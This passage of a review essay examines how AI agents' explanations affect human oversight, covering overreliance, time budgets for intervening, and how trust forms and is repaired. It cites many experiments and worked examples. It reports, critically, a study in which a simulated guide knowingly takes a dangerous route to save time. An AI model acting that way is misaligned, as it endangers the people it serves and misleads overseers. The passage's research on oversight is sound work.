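| The short note sounds reassuring, so the user expects one error in 100 | 0.01 × 0.6 × $40 = $0.24 | $0.50 | No |

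An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when people wouldn't otherwise check the agent's work, and when the explanation takes much less effort to read than the work would take to redo, would reveal an error, and doesn't make the action seem safer than it is. If the task is so easy that people check anyway, an explanation can only save them time.

An explanation could even make oversight worse. Suppose redoing the search costs $1.50 instead of $3. Without an explanation, the user redoes it for a net benefit of 30 cents and catches 90% of the errors. Reading the short note has a net benefit of 70 cents, so a sensible user does that instead and catches only 60%. The user is better off because they save effort, but more wrong purchases go through. If someone else has to pay for those purchases, the explanation leaves that person worse off.

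Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money people could earn. These results support the account, but almost any result would fit it if researchers guessed how much effort was involved after seeing the result. To address this, in the fifth study the researchers adapted a method for putting a price on mental effort and used it to measure how much people valued different explanations.

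*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with the vehicle task that supports parts of the account. Participants could pay to check the advice with a calculator. When an error would cost them more, they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice. With a more transparent display, they checked less often and were no more accurate, as one would expect if they used the display as a cheaper substitute for the calculator.

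How often people expect errors also seems to affect their checking. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* summarises an earlier study, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, in which participants knew how reliable the adviser was before each set of missions. The fuller display helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low but not when it was high. This is a problem for oversight because, as an agent improves, checking each action becomes less worthwhile and overseers become more likely to accept its remaining errors.

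The account could also explain why Wang and colleagues' explanations increased correct rejections while the Western Australian displays did not. The scouting robot's explanation took seconds to read and often exposed the error, and a wrong decision meant searching the whole town again. In the vehicle task, finding an error meant comparing the bars with the map, which is not much easier than doing the calculation without help. Students in the 2024 study could earn at most about 15 Australian cents per decision. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, and nobody has varied all these factors in a single experiment.

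One finding fits this account less well. In the first of Tatasciore and colleagues' two experiments, participants chose either the basic or the full display for each mission. They chose the full display more often when a mission looked difficult, as the account predicts, but not significantly more often when the penalty for an error was larger. The stakes may have been too small to affect their choice, although Tatasciore and colleagues doubt this because Loft and colleagues had used the same incentives successfully.

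### Getting people to check

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that help people understand the system and those that encourage them to consider the evidence for themselves. The second group includes cognitive forcing, which the paper credits to Buçinca and colleagues, and evaluative AI, which it credits to Miller. Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first or making them wait. Evaluative AI presents evidence for and against each option without recommending one.

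People who have to give their own answer before seeing the advice have already done most of the work, so comparing the two takes little extra effort. But this helps only if their own answers are accurate enough to reveal the agent's mistakes. They probably would be in the bird task, but in the hotel-review task people were right only 55% of the time, so many of their disagreements with the AI would be their own mistakes.

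A compulsory wait only removes the time people would save by accepting immediately. It doesn't make errors easier to see, and it delays right actions as well as wrong ones. If an agent is wrong once in 20 actions, a 30-second wait before each action adds up to ten minutes for every error. If people use the wait to find half of the errors, they wait 20 minutes for each one they catch. That could be worthwhile before deleting a company's files, but hardly before every click on a website.

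Milder ways of encouraging people to check have had disappointing results. Tatasciore and colleagues expected that people who chose the full display would study it more carefully. In two experiments with 73 and 88 students, participants chose it for only 39% and 43% of missions, although it appeared immediately and carried no penalty. About a fifth never chose it. Having the choice didn't make their decisions more accurate than seeing either display on every mission.

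Telling people when their trust was misplaced didn't help either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust was inappropriate saw a prompt to take their time and check the display carefully. Accuracy improved with the more transparent display but not with the prompt, which didn't make checking easier or the consequences of an error worse.

The vehicle task also provides a partial test of evaluative AI. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students different amounts of information, with a recommendation in only half of the experiment. They expected students to examine the information more closely without a recommendation. After each mission, students who had extra information judged whether it was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them, a statistically significant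 but very small difference.

Closer examination didn't lead to better choices. With recommendations, students decided faster and chose the right vehicle in 89% of missions, compared with 85% without. Extra information significantly improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation. However, the difference between its benefit with and without a recommendation was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that the information was useless on its own.

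The display in this experiment showed how each vehicle scored but gave no arguments for or against either one, so it was not a full version of evaluative AI. The students also had to judge the information after every mission, which gave them an unusual reason to look for errors. Requiring this in all conditions may have reduced the difference between having a recommendation and not having one.

Evaluative AI is also harder to use with an autonomous agent than with an adviser. An adviser can leave the decision open, but an agent that asks permission to buy a ticket has already chosen the ticket, so its request works as a recommendation. The agent could include evidence against the purchase in its request, for instance that it estimated one of the prices. If it had to stop and present every option neutrally, the user would be making the decisions they wanted to delegate.

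## What can an explanation do when the overseer has only seconds?

An agent that asks to buy a ticket can wait for the user to read its request, but a car that is about to change lanes can't wait for its overseer. Before the lane change takes effect, the overseer has to notice that something needs attention, take in the explanation, check it and intervene. The explanation uses up some of this time, but it can also save time by showing the overseer where to look.

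### A time budget

Suppose an agent that manages a company's files announces that it will delete a folder, and the overseer has 12 seconds to stop it. The agent has misread a log, and people are still using the folder. Assume the overseer takes 2 seconds to notice the message, reads 4 words a second, and takes 1 second to press stop.

| Seconds spent | No reason given | Eight-word reason | Forty-word reason |
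|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reading | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Checking | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Pressing stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 10 | 18 |

If the agent gives no reason for deleting a folder, the overseer has to open it and look for signs of use, and is 6 seconds late. The message "Deleting Archive: nobody has opened it since March" gives the overseer a single fact, which takes 5 seconds to check. A forty-word message containing the same fact also makes the overseer 6 seconds late.

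Even the short message leaves only 2 seconds to spare. An overseer who is looking at another screen and takes 5 seconds to notice it will be too late. The total time also varies. If it averages 10 seconds and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the overseer will miss the deadline about 16% of the time.

When the overseer doesn't respond in time, the outcome depends on the agent's default. Suppose an overseer judges every case correctly but is late for 16% of them. If the agent goes ahead unless somebody objects, 16% of its wrong actions get through. If it waits for approval, no wrong action gets through, but the overseer delays 16% of the right ones. An agent can safely wait before deleting a folder, but a car approaching a stopped lorry may have no safe way to wait, because staying in its lane is also an action.

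A good display can speed up the other steps. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues includes some evidence that people with more transparent displays started evasive manoeuvres sooner when a drone met a hazard, and took less time to evaluate plans for a joint helicopter and drone mission.

### Twenty-five seconds or twelve

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested a fuller display under time pressure in a version of the Western Australian vehicle task. Participants accepted or rejected automated advice after either 25 or 12 seconds. At 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. The fuller display improved accuracy and raised ratings of trust and usability, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

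A display can help people in a hurry without making haste any less harmful. Suppose, to invent some figures, that people with the basic display have a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5 at 25 seconds and 1.1 at 12, and that the fuller display adds 0.3 at either speed. The fuller display raises hurried people from 1.1 to 1.4, but they are still 0.4 below people who use it for 25 seconds. To close that gap, it would have to help more at 12 seconds than at 25, which seems unlikely because checking its details against the map takes time.

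Time pressure and transparency may also affect different errors. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tatasciore and Loft's participants detected fewer of the automation's errors under high time pressure. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that the fuller display mostly helped them accept correct advice. If so, the display did little to reduce the missed errors that time pressure made more common.

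### Who looks first

People who are short of time might cope by relying on a good automated aid. Rieger and Manzey (2020) tested this in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* by giving participants either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect each X-ray image of luggage. Some worked alone, and others had an aid of high or low reliability.

In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, and rushing harmed performance with or without an aid. In the second, the advice came after people had inspected the image, and rushing harmed only those working without an aid. Neither experiment found that rushing improved overall performance, which could have happened if it had led people to follow an aid that was more accurate than they were. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

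In a puzzle experiment reported in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), it also mattered whether people saw the AI's advice before or after making their own judgement. The 316 participants played doctors and used a list of rules to work out which medicine suited a sick alien. The AI recommended a medicine and explained its choice by naming an intermediate symptom that led to it. It picked the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. With one point for the best medicine and half a point for a second-best one, the AI alone would have averaged 0.70 per puzzle.

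Some participants also saw a timer that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien and turned red at zero, though they could still answer after that. Overreliance here is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed.

| | No advice | Advice first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without timer | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Score with timer | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
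| Seconds per alien without timer | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per alien with timer | 44 | 41 | 55 |
| Overreliance without timer | – | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Overreliance with timer | – | 0.59 | 0.44 |

When the advice came first, the timer raised overreliance from 41% to 59%. But the score fell by only 3 points, compared with 15 for people without advice, and people spent little more than half as long on each alien. Relying on the AI worked well for the average score, but it would be a bad choice in a hospital if the extra mistakes harmed patients. People who had to answer before seeing the advice overrelied less under the timer but took 14 seconds longer per alien. Every recommendation came with an explanation, so we can't tell from this experiment what the explanations added.

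Asking people to answer before they see the advice may be worth the extra seconds only for some people and some cases. In an exploratory analysis, participants who tended to rely too much on the advice scored 70% on hard puzzles under the timer when they had to answer first, and 55% when the advice came first. The other participants scored about the same on hard puzzles in either order, and were faster when the advice came first.

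More time also helps only if people know enough to use it. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* by Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course, with help from an AI. After some practice, they had between 10 and 25 seconds to judge each of 36 students. In eight cases of medium difficulty, the researchers reversed the AI's correct prediction before showing it. People rejected 48% of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

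In the other 28 cases, people disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, and the additional 15 seconds made no visible difference. The AI was wrong in seven of those cases, so people must have accepted more than half of those errors, probably because they didn't know enough to spot them.

Rastogi and colleagues propose giving people more time for cases in which the AI is less confident. If 20 cases in 100 are low-confidence, an overseer could spend 25 seconds on each of those and 10 on each of the rest, for an average of 13. In a second experiment, this policy left overall performance roughly unchanged, but it helped people reject wrong, low-confidence predictions when they also saw the AI's confidence. Its weakness is that the AI's confident errors get the least attention.

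Time pressure can make people rely less on an AI's advice. In experiments by Cao and colleagues (2023), which Swaroop and colleagues summarise, people gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. They usually relied on the advice less when they had less time to reconsider, while shortening the time for their first answer did not consistently make them rely on it more.

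People in a hurry may keep whatever answer they have first, which would explain much of this evidence. Haste would then increase reliance on the AI when they see its answer first, and reduce it when they have already formed their own and have no time to reconsider. An autonomous agent usually proposes an action before the overseer has thought about it, so haste would tend to favour the agent's choice.

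### When leaning on the agent pays

Following an agent more closely under time pressure improves results on average if the agent is much better at the task than a hurried person. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants said whether both photos showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer with no time limit.

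People were right 65.3% of the time at first and 78.9% after seeing the system's answer. They improved more after a 2-second look than after a 10-second one, and they changed their minds more often (in 17.7% of cases compared with 14.8%). Their first answers were worse after the shorter look, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more chances to switch. The higher rate of switching therefore doesn't necessarily mean that haste made them more trusting.

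The system was 92.3% accurate, so they would have scored even higher by always adopting its answer. They reached 77.6% after a 2-second look and 79.8% after a 10-second look. When the system was wrong, people's accuracy fell between their first and final answers, by 44% after 2 seconds and 31% after 10. The difference between the two falls wasn't statistically significant, but the system made only two mistakes at each speed, too few for a firm conclusion.

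People can rely on an aid by searching less themselves. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) asked participants to find target letters in a simulated medical image and tracked their search through mouse movements. Participants searched less under time pressure, and also when they had an aid. The highly reliable aid offset the harm from time pressure, but people who used it still had lower sensitivity than the aid alone.

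A hurried check is worth having only if the errors it catches would do more harm than its needless stops. Suppose an agent is right in 95 actions out of 100, and a hurried overseer stops half of the wrong actions but also 10% of the right ones. On average, the overseer catches 2.5 errors and makes 9.5 needless stops. This is better than accepting everything only if a missed error does more than 3.8 times as much harm as a needless stop. With a few more seconds, the overseer might catch four of the five errors and stop only 5% of the right actions. The check would then be worthwhile if a missed error did more than about 1.2 times as much harm. Accepting the agent's actions unchecked is therefore better when its errors are rare and minor and a hurried person judges badly, but not when one error could kill someone.

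### Before or after the vehicle acts

The timing of an explanation can affect trust as well as the chance to intervene. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look who's talking now*, compared timings in a driving simulator. Each of 32 people took four drives in a fully self-driving car. In one drive the car gave no explanations. In another it explained each action 7 seconds beforehand, and in a third within 1 second afterward. In the fourth it explained its plan and, 7 seconds later, asked for permission.

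People rated their trust highest when the car explained itself before acting. Explanations after the action didn't have this benefit, and averaged across both kinds of explanation, trust was no higher than with no explanation. Anxiety and workload didn't differ significantly. When the car asked permission, people could veto the action, but they rated this car as less intelligent than the one that explained and went ahead. The two ranked about equally when people ordered the four drives by trust.

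One of the early messages was "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." At two and a half words a second, it takes about 2.4 seconds to say, which leaves more than 4 seconds to look at the road and object to the car's decision. But the car always behaved reasonably and participants were told not to take over, so the experiment can't show whether those seconds would have helped anyone stop a mistake. The events also differed between drives. In the drive with late explanations, a truck stopped abruptly, which may itself have lowered trust. A car also can't announce an event like that 7 seconds ahead.

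### Which words, and in what form

The wording of an explanation matters when the overseer has only seconds. A "how" message describes the action, and a "why" message gives the reason. Avgousti's thesis, *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, gives the examples "The car is stopping" and "Obstacle ahead". Koo and colleagues (2015) compared the two types of message in a car that still needed a driver, and gave every message before the car acted.

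In Koo and colleagues' experiment, as Du and colleagues report it, people who heard only how the car was acting drove least safely. Those who heard both how and why drove most safely, but the why message alone produced the most positive feelings. Drivers can learn where to look from a why message, whereas a how message mostly repeats what they are about to feel. Hearing both takes longer, so the safest version might not fit into a shorter warning.

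Drivers can listen to an explanation while watching the road, but speech is slower than reading and they can't skim it. At the speeds assumed above, an eight-word message takes 3.2 seconds to hear and 2 to read, but a driver who has to look down at a screen first could easily lose the 1.2 seconds that reading saves. Avgousti compared spoken and written explanations with 36 people in a virtual-reality car. Spoken explanations raised trust more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Here too the car's planned behaviour was safe, so the experiment measured only needless interventions.

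A very simple message may be enough to prevent needless interventions, which is useful in its own right. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* describes an experiment in which remote operators of automated vehicles sometimes worked without a visual alert about the vehicle's state. Operators were more likely to intervene without the alert, apparently because nothing reassured them that they could leave the vehicle alone. The researchers had expected them to miss more occasions when they had to step in.

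### What people can learn beforehand

Some of the explaining can happen before the overseer has to make a decision. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, recommend that teams prepare "plays", patterns of joint action as in a sports playbook, and rehearse them in realistic scenarios. They also suggest agreeing in advance how much the agent may do alone and what it will report, and adjusting the amount of information to the user's attention and situation. They based this advice on earlier research and two expert workshops, and did not test it as a whole.

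Suppose the overseer of a firefighting robot learns in training that "heat" means the robot's sensor reads above its limit and the robot will turn back to the stairwell, and that steam can cause a false reading. During a fire, the robot can then explain itself in one word, and an overseer who sees steam on the camera knows at once why the robot might be wrong. The robot still has to report current facts, such as whether a corridor is hot, because the overseer can't learn those in training. But the overseer no longer has to learn what the reports mean while the robot is moving.

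Practice can also teach bad habits. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people treated aliens in alternating five-minute sessions with and without a timer. After a timed session, they kept up much the same pace without the timer. A team that rehearses at full speed with an agent that is always right may likewise learn to approve its actions quickly and keep doing so when there is time to check. Rehearsals should therefore include wrong actions by the agent, and some rehearsals should be slow enough for people to practise finding the reason.

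### Emergencies

Haste is most dangerous in emergencies, where people may trust an agent despite what they know about it. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. A robot first guided each participant to a meeting room, and did so badly for half of them. Then, in an emergency simulated with artificial smoke and a fire alarm, the robot offered to show the way out. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had seen it fail minutes earlier.

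These people had seen how the robot performed and knew the way they had come in, so an explanation of its earlier failure might have changed little. Following the robot wasn't necessarily a mistake, since an unfamiliar exit can be a good one. But in a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had entered. Robinette and colleagues had no comparison group without an alarm, so they can't say how much of this trust came from urgency. Some participants may also have assumed that a university would not lead them into danger.

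Explanations may persuade overseers least when they have doubts. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, asked 263 people without medical training to evaluate an AI's decisions about which casualties to treat first. Explanations affected trust most when the AI's choice matched the participant's own. This was a pilot study, and the overall drop in trust without explanations wasn't statistically significant. If the pattern holds, explanations mainly make people surer of decisions they already agree with, which would not help an overseer catch an error.

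Time pressure can also make people feel slightly less responsible for a decision. Salatino and colleagues had 36 military cadets and officers decide whether to launch simulated drone strikes, with either 15 or 4 seconds for each decision. Participants rated their responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. The ratings were slightly lower with 4 seconds than with 15 (71 versus 73), and with AI advice than without it (69 versus 75). The only effect on decisions that Salatino and colleagues report came from the type of scenario, so the experiment gives no evidence that time pressure or AI advice led to more strikes.

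The 2026 war on Iran raised these questions outside the laboratory. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled military system from the company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, because 50 teams working in parallel could have taken 72 minutes over each one, and officers may have approved some targets well in advance. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The public record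 doesn't settle whether Maven recommended the school as a target, what the person who approved the strike saw, or whether that person had the time and information to doubt it. If the intelligence was out of date, an explanation that repeated it accurately could still have misled the overseer, unless it also gave the date of the intelligence.

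## How fast does trust form, fall and recover, and can explanation change the pace?

An overseer who first meets an agent in an emergency has little time to learn how reliable it is. Designers therefore want explanations to make trust form faster. This can mean that trust rises sooner or that it reaches the right level sooner. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time and an overseer expects it to be right 50% of the time. If an explanation raises that expectation to 90% within a minute, the expectation goes from 10 points too low to 30 points too high. For an overseer who starts at 90%, reaching the right level sooner means losing trust sooner. Most experiments on the pace of trust measure only whether it rises.

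### Trust without a shared history

Teams that form for a single job can't wait for trust to build up. *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (Meyerson, Weick and Kramer, 1996) used the term "swift trust" for trust that forms quickly between people who know little or nothing about one another. They provisionally assume that their new teammates are competent and share their goal, and start work on that basis.

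*Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024) says that swift trust in a robot teammate can rest on the setting, a person's general tendency to trust, surface cues such as the robot's appearance, and "imported information" such as the reputation of the robot's supplier. Swift trust is fast by definition, but it is accurate only if these sources are good evidence of reliability. A certificate from a body that tests robots could be good evidence, whereas a sturdy-looking chassis is weak evidence.

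Milivojevic and colleagues recruited 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter in Bristol. Each worked with two small wheeled robots to check a mock building for gas leaks after a fire. Participants scanned codes with a tablet, and when a code indicated a damaged pipe, they had to call a robot over to inspect it with them. The robots seemed autonomous, but experimenters were driving them. For half the participants, the robots stopped answering calls for three minutes. The tablet showed "Possible communications problem" when this began, and "Robot is unavailable" after each call.

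In interviews, one participant said they initially trusted the robots because they assumed the university wouldn't have brought people in if the robots might fail. Another thought the robots looked well made, like little Mars rovers, while someone else dismissed them as toys. Some participants believed one robot was much faster than the other, although the two had identical hardware and moved at about the same speed.

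After the task, people who had experienced the outage trusted the robots significantly less than those who hadn't. One participant first blamed a signal fault, but began to doubt the robots' integrity after three or four unanswered calls, even though the tablet had mentioned a communications problem. Some people regained part of their trust once the robots responded again, and one described this as going back to "half trust". Participants answered questionnaires only before and after the task, so the results can't show how quickly trust fell or recovered. They also can't show whether the lower trust was a mistake, because a robot that doesn't answer calls for three minutes during a search for gas leaks deserves less trust than one that does.

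A new teammate's words can affect trust before any work begins. Capiola, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Role of Self-Awareness on Trust-Relevant Criteria*, paired 128 people online with a partner who sent scripted messages. The partner either boasted that the game would be easy or modestly promised to try hard. People rated the modest partner higher for integrity and benevolence. The partner then added either ten or three pieces to a shared puzzle. This behaviour had a strong effect, and the earlier modesty didn't change how people reacted to it. An agent's opening explanation may lose its effect just as quickly. However, participants here believed their partner was human, and the modest message gave no real information about how the partner would play.

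### A model of trust over time

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe the pace of trust with two running totals. One total, α, represents a person's good experiences with a robot, and the other, β, represents the bad ones. Predicted trust is

trust = α ÷ (α + β).

Each success adds a weight w_s to α, and each failure adds a weight w_f to β. The starting values represent the attitude the person brings to the first task. (Strictly, trust in the model follows a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1, and this fraction is its average.)

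Here is a person who starts with α = β = 2 and for whom a failure counts three times as much as a success:

| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Four successes | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| One failure | 6 | 5 | 0.55 |
| Nine more successes | 15 | 5 | 0.75 |

A single failure removes about four fifths of the trust that four successes had added, and the robot needs nine more successes to regain it. In general, the number of successes needed is (w_f ÷ w_s) × (α ÷ β), where α and β are the totals just before the failure. After a long record of success, a failure lowers trust less, but recovery takes more successes. After 40 consecutive successes, this person's trust would be 0.95, and one failure would lower it only to 0.89, but the robot would then need 63 more successes to restore it.

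In an experiment with a table-clearing robot, *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found that failures reduced trust more when trust was higher. This is compatible with Guo and Yang's model, in which a failure reduces trust by trust × w_f ÷ (α + β + w_f). The fall grows with trust and shrinks with experience, so both patterns can occur.

The model also gives the level at which trust eventually settles. For a robot that succeeds with probability r, this is

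r × w_s ÷ [r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f].

If successes have a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 3, trust in a robot that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.75. With equal weights, it settles at 0.90. If we read trust as an estimate of reliability, the person in the table will underrate this robot however long they work with it. Giving failures extra weight may still be sensible when they have serious consequences, because a trust rating can reflect how bad a failure would be as well as how likely it is.

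Guo and Yang fitted the model to data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials with simulated drones that looked for threats. For most people, failures affected trust more than successes did. The model learned from each person's first ten trust ratings and every tenth one after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for adapted versions of two older models. The pattern didn't hold for a few people whose trust swung widely throughout, or for four who reported almost no trust from beginning to end.

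*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found a similar imbalance in an experiment with robots. Average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a successful delivery, then fell to 57.0 after a failure. After one failure, 90% of people were willing to let the robot try again, but after two only 63% were.

Guo and Yang assume that the robot's reliability never changes and that people learn at once whether it succeeded. The first assumption fails when a software update changes an agent's reliability, and the second fails when an agent makes a purchase whose faults appear a month later. A person who doesn't notice a failure may well count it as a success, and their trust will then rise when it should fall.

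### Where an explanation could enter

The model has no term for explanations, but they could affect it in several ways. An explanation before the first task, for example, could change the starting values. If a briefing is as convincing as six successes, α starts at 8 instead of 2, and trust is 0.80 before the robot has done anything. This is about as fast as trust can rise, and the result is the same whether or not the briefing is true.

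Explaining a failure could reduce its weight. If the weight in the example drops from 3 to 1, trust falls to 0.67 instead of 0.55, and it takes three successes to recover instead of nine. For the robot that succeeds 90% of the time, a failure weight of 1 would also bring trust to the right level in the long run. But if the robot explained its failures so well that each counted only half as much as a success, trust would end up at about 0.95, which is too high.

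An explanation could also count as evidence. *TIP* (2023) extends this kind of model to teams in which people tell one another how much they trust a robot, and each report changes the listener's α and β. It assumes that people report their trust truthfully, an assumption that may not hold for an agent describing its own abilities.

An explanation would help an overseer most by letting them keep separate totals for different conditions. Suppose the four successes came in clear weather and the failure in fog. An overseer who learns that fog caused the failure can leave trust in clear weather at 0.75 and lower trust in fog from 0.50 to 0.29. Overall trust then matters less, because the overseer knows when to be careful. This works only if the explanation is faithful. If the real cause was a failing camera, the overseer will keep trusting the robot too much on clear days.

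### After a failure

Trust repair is anything an agent does to restore trust after losing it, such as apologising, explaining, denying responsibility or promising to do better. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes the results of these strategies with robots as mixed.

*Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2021) tested regret and explanation separately. In a game like a first-person shooter, 66 people tried to reach their base with advice from a virtual robot. The robot's first piece of advice was correct, but the second time it said no enemies were near, and one then appeared. The robot admitted to everyone that its advice had been wrong. Some people also heard an explanation (the enemy's weapon, which was an ally's, had misled the robot's classifier), some heard "I am really sorry", some heard both, and some neither.

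Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.06 to 4.01 after the failure, then rose to 4.44 after the message and the next piece of advice. The recovery was clearly significant only for people who heard both regret and an explanation. It narrowly missed significance with regret alone and was not significant with an explanation alone. Kox and colleagues conclude that regret was crucial.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. The people who heard both had lost more trust before the robot said anything, so they had more to regain, and part of their recovery may have been ordinary drift back towards the average. They still ended with less trust than the people who heard neither. The messages also made no significant difference to people's stated willingness to follow the robot's next advice, and that willingness matters more to an overseer than how people feel about the robot.

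The experiment measured whether trust rose but could not show whether the explanation made trust more accurate. Someone who knows that captured weapons confuse the robot can be wary when enemies might be carrying them, but that situation did not come up again. In the debriefing, some participants said the explanation reassured them, while others, perhaps with better reason, became suspicious because the robot seemed to be working at the edge of its abilities.

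An explanation can also reveal that the agent's priorities differ from the overseer's. In Kox, Hennekens and colleagues' *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), 44 students followed a virtual human or robot guide through two simulated military missions, and an explosive went off ahead of them in each. In one mission, the guide explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it explained that it had knowingly taken the quickest route despite the danger. Students rated the guide from 1 to 5 before and after each explanation.

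| Rating of the guide | Explained as an error | Explained as a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 2.4 to 3.0 | 2.4 to 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 3.1 to 3.8 | 3.2 to 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.0 to 3.8 | 3.1 to 3.2 |

The second explanation mostly failed to raise the students' trust, but it may have brought that trust closer to the right level by lowering it. A guide that will risk a person's safety to save time should lose that person's trust in its benevolence, and the students could hardly have learned from the explosion alone that their guide would do this.

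Mehrotra and colleagues measured both appropriate trust and self-reported trust in the calorie experiment, which compared people's beliefs and choices with the correct answers. Explanations that were open about possible bias in the data or the algorithm led to appropriate trust more often than explanations that were honest about the assistant's capability. Yet in preliminary results, the explanations that were honest about capability produced the highest self-reported trust (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2023). A designer who wanted people to rely on the right answers would therefore choose openness about bias, even though honesty about capability raised reported trust more.

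Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) concludes from earlier research that combining an explanation with an apology is among the most effective repair strategies for robots. It also cites an experiment in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that hadn't responded to its first failure. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes work by Esterwood and Robert in which no strategy fully restored trust after several failures, although the next failure may have come too soon for trust to recover. Full recovery would be a bad result if the robot keeps failing, because people would then trust it too much.

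### Explaining more when trust seems low

An agent could save the overseer time by giving longer explanations only when they seem needed. *Tailoring User-Aware Agent Explanations to Properly Align Human Trust* (Vogel, 2022) describes an agent built to do this in a simulated search-and-rescue task. The agent estimated a person's trust from how many of its suggestions they ignored, giving less weight to suggestions it was unsure about. When estimated trust was highest, it gave only the suggestion. As the estimate fell, it added its confidence, then the factors behind the suggestion, and finally a counterexample.

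Eleven people worked with this agent and 15 with a version that chose explanations at random. Vogel found no significant difference in trust, performance or satisfaction. The groups were small, but the estimate of trust was also poor, correlating at only 0.19 with the trust people reported. People may ignore a suggestion because they know something the agent doesn't, or because they are busy. Even with a perfect estimate, the agent would have responded to low trust without checking whether that trust was too low.

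Vogel also worked on *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2023), so the two studies may share data. The personalization study compared random explanations with explanations adapted to people's trust, workload or performance, in an experiment with 60 people. Adapting the explanations could raise trust and satisfaction but could also reduce the team's performance, so the higher trust is not clearly an improvement.

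### Closed-loop calibration

A better version would compare the overseer's trust with what the agent can actually do. This is the idea behind closed-loop calibration, which Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, tested on a program that labels pictures of animals and vehicles. The loop works as follows:

1. The program labels a picture, and a separate neural network estimates whether the label is right. The researchers trained this network to output 1 for correct labels and 0 for wrong ones.
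2. Another network estimates the person's trust from the program's accuracy, its confidence and whether the person has gone along with its requests for help.
3. The program uses these estimates to decide whether to ask for help. The screen shows either "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance", and the person has five seconds to decide whether to step in.
4. The person sees the program's label and confidence and rates their trust, and the loop starts again with the next picture.

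In principle, the program communicates when the person's trust doesn't match its capability, but the tested versions did this only roughly. In the first round of the experiment, the program asked for help when its confidence was below a threshold, which moved up or down depending on how the person had responded. In the second round, it used its confidence and the estimate of trust to predict whether the person would help.

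Eight people took part in each round, all of them engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, where the researchers also worked. Everyone used two programs that were each right 80% of the time. One had the trained self-assessment, and the other used the probability that an ordinary image classifier assigns to its own label, which is often too high for wrong answers. These are the first-round averages for 50 pictures:

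| | Ordinary probability | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
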